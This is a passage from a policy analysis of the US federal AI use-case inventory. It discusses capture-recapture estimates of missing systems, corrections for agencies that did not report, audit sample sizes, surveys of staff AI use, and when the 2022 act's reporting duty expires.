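Banks and colleagues called their two estimates the lower and upper bounds, but the true number could be higher than both. The agencies that did not respond might have had more deaths than those that did, and both estimates could be too low if prominent cases were likely to appear on both lists. A sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions the analyst chooses to vary.

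For capture-recapture, the analyst can vary how closely the two lists are related. The usual measure is an odds ratio: how many times higher the odds of appearing in the contract records are for a system in the inventory than for one that isn't. The number of systems in neither list is then

odds ratio × (inventory only × contracts only) ÷ both = odds ratio × (36 × 16) ÷ 24

| Odds ratio | Systems in neither list | Estimated total |
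|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (lists overlap less than by chance) | 12 | 88 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 24 | 100 |
| 2 | 48 | 124 |
| 4 | 96 | 172 |

In the example with prominent and obscure systems, the odds ratio is about 2, which explains why the true total was 125. An analyst who had only the two lists couldn't have known this. A government could get a realistic range by auditing a few agencies thoroughly, calculating the odds ratio in each, and applying those values to the rest.

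The right correction depends on what is missing and why:

| What is missing | Most suitable correction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies whose silence depends on size or another known trait | Poststratification | Enough respondents in each group, who are similar to the silent agencies in it |
| Employees whose AI use affects whether they answer | Response times or repeated requests | Tens of thousands of dated replies, and a steady difference in willingness to answer |
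| Agencies that are silent for unknown reasons | Follow-up of a random sample | Access to nearly all of the chosen agencies |
| Systems missing from agencies' inventories | Capture-recapture, or an audit of randomly chosen offices | Separate lists with reliable matches, or access to the offices |
| Scattered blanks | Imputation | Similar entries that have answers |
| A question that a whole department left blank | Sensitivity analysis, until the department answers | A plausible range for the department |
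| Agencies outside the frame, such as the Defense Department | None of these | A wider frame, or evidence from outside the inventory |

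## What reliable measurement would require

Statistical corrections depend on facts that only the government has, such as how many agencies had to report and why a field is empty. The US government could supply most of these facts by changing how it runs the existing inventory. Das and colleagues, Brookings and GAO have proposed several of the changes below.

### A list of every agency that must answer

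OMB's file does not show how many agencies had to report, so nobody can calculate a response rate. OMB could publish a list with a row for each agency and bureau, marked "filed", "no AI", "exempt" or "no answer". Neither Brookings nor Das and colleagues ask for such a list.

The list would take little work to produce, because OMB already receives the inventories and an email from each agency that reports no AI. Those agencies also post a notice on their own websites, but counting the notices now requires visiting every site. The U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, which contains the 2022 inventory act, encourages OMB to set up a central public directory. Brookings wants AI.gov to collect the documents agencies already have to publish, including old ones.

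A report of no AI also needs some evidence, since the Small Business Administration once reported none after searching a single office. Das and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of agencies' plans for complying with OMB's 2024 memorandum did not explain how their inventories would be comprehensive. An agency that reports no AI could name the offices it asked and the official who vouches for the answer. A commission with 30 employees might do this in an hour. A large department would need much longer, but it is also more likely to have overlooked something.

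### Identifiers, old answers and reasons for blanks

Das et al. and Brookings both want each use case to keep the same identification number from year to year. OMB already has a field for this number and forbids agencies from reusing the numbers of retired use cases. But it also lets agencies delete the numbers from their public lists, and withdrawing that permission would take almost no effort. One possible objection is that a gap in sequential numbers, such as a jump from 14 to 16, would show that an agency had probably withheld a use case. Random numbers would avoid this problem.

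Numbers link the entries, but readers also need to know what changed and why. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acknowledged that an inaccurate result from its Hurricane Score tool could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 DHS named false positives and bias as risks and reported an established process for contesting the outcome. In 2025 it named only false positives, dropped country of origin from the tool's demographic features, and said the law precluded an appeal. DHS explained none of these changes, and it retired the tool in July 2026.

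Das and colleagues recommend keeping old answers visible with their dates and logging every change to the questions. When a use case enters or leaves a high-risk category, they want the agency to give the old and new labels, the responsible office and the evidence, and to say whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. The extra work would be modest. Among the use cases they matched between 2024 and 2025, 44 left the top category and 21 entered it, so agencies would have had to write 65 explanations.

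Das and colleagues also want the public file to distinguish a blank from a pending update, a requirement that has ended, an answer withheld by law and "not applicable". Agencies could, however, use "pending" as a permanent excuse for not answering. Das and colleagues do not suggest a time limit, but OMB could count an answer as blank if it was still pending after, say, 90 days.

Canada will soon face the same choices, because its second AI register, due by the end of 2026, will replace the first. Das and colleagues expect the new entries to overwrite the old ones unless Canada adds permanent identifiers and records which fields change.

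### Questions that stay the same

OMB's file had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2024, OMB asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60 percent of the answers were "no". It dropped the question in 2025, so nobody can tell from the inventory whether agencies now let AI act alone more often.

Rewording a question can also create a false trend. Das and colleagues found that the share of use cases with some in-house development rose from 60.0 to 77.4 percent among 425 with answers in both years. But OMB had reworded the options, so agencies may have brought work in-house or may have read the question differently. OMB could have tested this by using the old wording for a random half of the use cases. With about 200 in each half, it would almost certainly have detected a wording effect as large as 17 points.

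OMB could fix a core of about ten questions for five years. They might cover the AI's purpose, office, supplier, stage, start date and number of users, how many cases it affects each year, whether it affects individuals, whether a person reviews each output first, and whether people can appeal. The start date would help separate new AI from newly listed AI, and the number of cases would show the scale of each use. (No named source proposes this particular set.)

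A fixed core of questions can become outdated. A list of AI techniques written in 2023 might well have left out agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), which OMB included in 2025. OMB could put questions about AI techniques in a supplement that changes every year.

### An audit that estimates what is missing

GAO recommended that the IRS check the quality of its inventory entries and explain more clearly to staff what belongs in the inventory. Both steps would help, but neither would measure the omission rate, the share of systems that should be in the inventory but aren't. To estimate that rate, an auditor has to search randomly chosen offices, contracts and software lists for AI systems, then check whether each one is in the inventory.

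Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and the auditor wants to be within five percentage points of it in 95 samples out of 100. The required number of systems is

1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.05² = 246

If the auditor has no idea of the rate, the safe choice is to plan for 50 percent, which requires 385 systems.

The actual audit would have to be larger for two reasons. An office that forgot one system probably forgot others, so ten systems from one office provide less information than ten from different offices. With ten systems per office and a correlation of 0.1 within offices, the standard adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 470 systems in 47 offices. Most records also have nothing to do with AI. If only one in four involves an AI system, the auditor needs to screen about 1,880 records to find 470 systems.

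If screening a record takes an hour and checking a system takes two days, this would take five or six people a year. These times are guesses, but the cost looks small next to federal spending on AI. The IRS estimated that its two main AI units alone spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024.

An omission rate of 20 percent, give or take five percentage points, would mean that between about 640 and 1,200 use cases were missing from a list of 3,611. That range is wide, but nobody has produced an estimate so far.

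GAO or the inspectors general would be better placed to run the audit than OMB or the agencies' chief AI officers, who are also responsible for promoting AI. The auditors would need access to sensitive offices too.

### Counting the people who use AI

The government also needs a survey of its staff. A random sample of 3,000 employees with an 80 percent response rate would give 2,400 replies and a margin of error of about two points. The 600 missing replies could cause a much larger error, so the government would do better to spend money on getting them than on inviting more people. The survey should ask about a short period, such as the past week.

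OPM no longer runs the government-wide staff survey, so another body, such as the Census Bureau, would have to do this one.

To check the answers, agencies could require software suppliers by contract to report weekly usage totals. One standard report from Microsoft would cover many agencies, since most of those in OMB's commercial file named its Copilot. OMB's form should also have separate entries for the number of licenses and the number of users.

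Relying on old logs would be risky. According to the National Archives memo *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Agencies may also destroy some AI records as soon as they no longer need them. An auditor who arrives a year later may find nothing, so agencies should save the weekly totals.

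### How much precision each decision needs

An audit large enough for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. The table assumes that 3,611 use cases are listed, that 20 percent of the true total are missing from the list, and that the auditor can sample systems one at a time. If the auditor instead checked several systems in each office, the audit would need to cover more systems in total.

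| Purpose | Systems to check |
|---|---|
| Estimate the national omission rate within 5 points | 246 |
| Measure the change in that rate between two years within 5 points | 492 each year |
| Estimate the rate at each of the five largest agencies within 5 points | About 800 in total |
| Have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe system, if 1% are unsafe | 299 |
| Have a 95% chance of finding one particular unsafe system | About 4,290 of 4,514 |

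A legislator who wants to know whether reporting is improving needs about twice as many checks each year as one who wants a single estimate, because both years' results contain chance error. Checking the same offices each year would reduce the error, but those offices might start reporting better because they expect to be checked.

Comparing agencies is harder. If the auditor knows two agencies' omission rates to within five points each, the difference between them is uncertain by about seven points, so a ranking based on these rates would often be wrong. For a small agency with five use cases, the auditor might as well check all five.

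Random sampling is a poor way to find one dangerous system, because the sample of 246 would have only about a one in 18 chance of including it. Complaints from the public, warnings from staff and searches of the offices that make the most serious decisions are more likely to find it, but they can't produce a national rate. An oversight body therefore needs both random sampling and these other methods.

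### The case against more reporting

Some agencies have lost many of the people who would do this work. The IRS's research and analytics unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. Filling in forms leaves the remaining staff less time to test models. If OMB asked all 23 general questions about all 3,611 use cases, agencies would have to fill in about 83,000 fields a year.

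OMB could reduce agencies' work by filling in last year's answers and asking agencies to correct them. Busy officials might approve old answers without reading them, so OMB should still ask for fresh answers about the stage of development and the number of users. It could also ask for less detail about low-risk uses.

Security is a good reason to keep some entries private, but OMB could still publish the number of withheld use cases in each department and the legal reason for withholding them, much like the aggregate figures that its 2024 instructions required. If even a total might reveal too much about a small agency, OMB could publish a combined total for several agencies.

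OMB is also right that listing every use of commercial AI would be impractical. If ten offices in each of 45 agencies used such tools for all 20 tasks on OMB's form, separate entries would add 9,000 lines, about two and a half times the current inventory. Usage totals from suppliers would be more useful and take far less work.

The hardest objection to answer is that stricter rules may lead agencies to classify their AI so that the rules do not apply. In August 2026, OPM advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category that requires more scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be a correct reading of the "principal basis" test, but it could remove the risk questions for many hiring tools at once, without any change in how the tools work.

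If agencies had to answer the core questions about every deployed use that affects individuals, whatever its label, they would gain less by relabeling. Congress could also treat omissions more leniently when agencies report them themselves than when auditors find them. Neither step would stop an agency from deciding that a system isn't AI. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as use cases while others had not. An auditor who applied one definition to every agency could at least measure how much such choices affect the count.

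### When the legal duty expires

Under the 2022 act, OMB had to start requiring inventories within 60 days of the act's enactment on December 23, 2022, and continue for five years. The duty lasts until February 21, 2028 if the five years began when the 60 days ended, or until December 23, 2027 if they began at enactment. The later date fits the wording better, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also describes the five years as following the 60-day deadline. Congress gave two other parts of the act an explicit end date five years after enactment, but did not do so for the inventory.

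The difference could affect the 2027 inventory. If OMB keeps the 2025 timetable, agencies will file in late December 2027 and publish in late January 2028. Under the earlier date, the legal duty would end before they had to publish, and only the executive order and OMB's memorandum would still require publication.

No bill to extend the duty seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The yearly defense authorization bill, which included the original act, would be an obvious place for an extension. OMB does not appear to have published any changes for the 2026 round either.

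Members of Congress have proposed other measures that could affect oversight:

- In April, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). It has sections on agency AI officers and GAO reports, but none of its section titles mentions inventories.
- In May, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the Small Business Administration to report on its AI use every year, FedScoop reported.
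- In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a broader AI bill. It would have GAO evaluate the government's progress in adopting AI, according to FedScoop.

GAO could include the random audit in its reports if Congress asked for it. If Congress extends the inventory duty, it could also settle how to treat commercial software. The 2022 act excludes common commercial products with embedded AI from its definition of an "AI system", but requires agencies to list "use cases", a term it does not define. OMB has concluded that agencies can't omit commercial uses entirely, but a future administration could interpret the act differently.

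Only Congress can remove the act's exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Without a new law, OMB could publish the list of agencies, restore the identification numbers and add codes for missing answers in the 2026 file.
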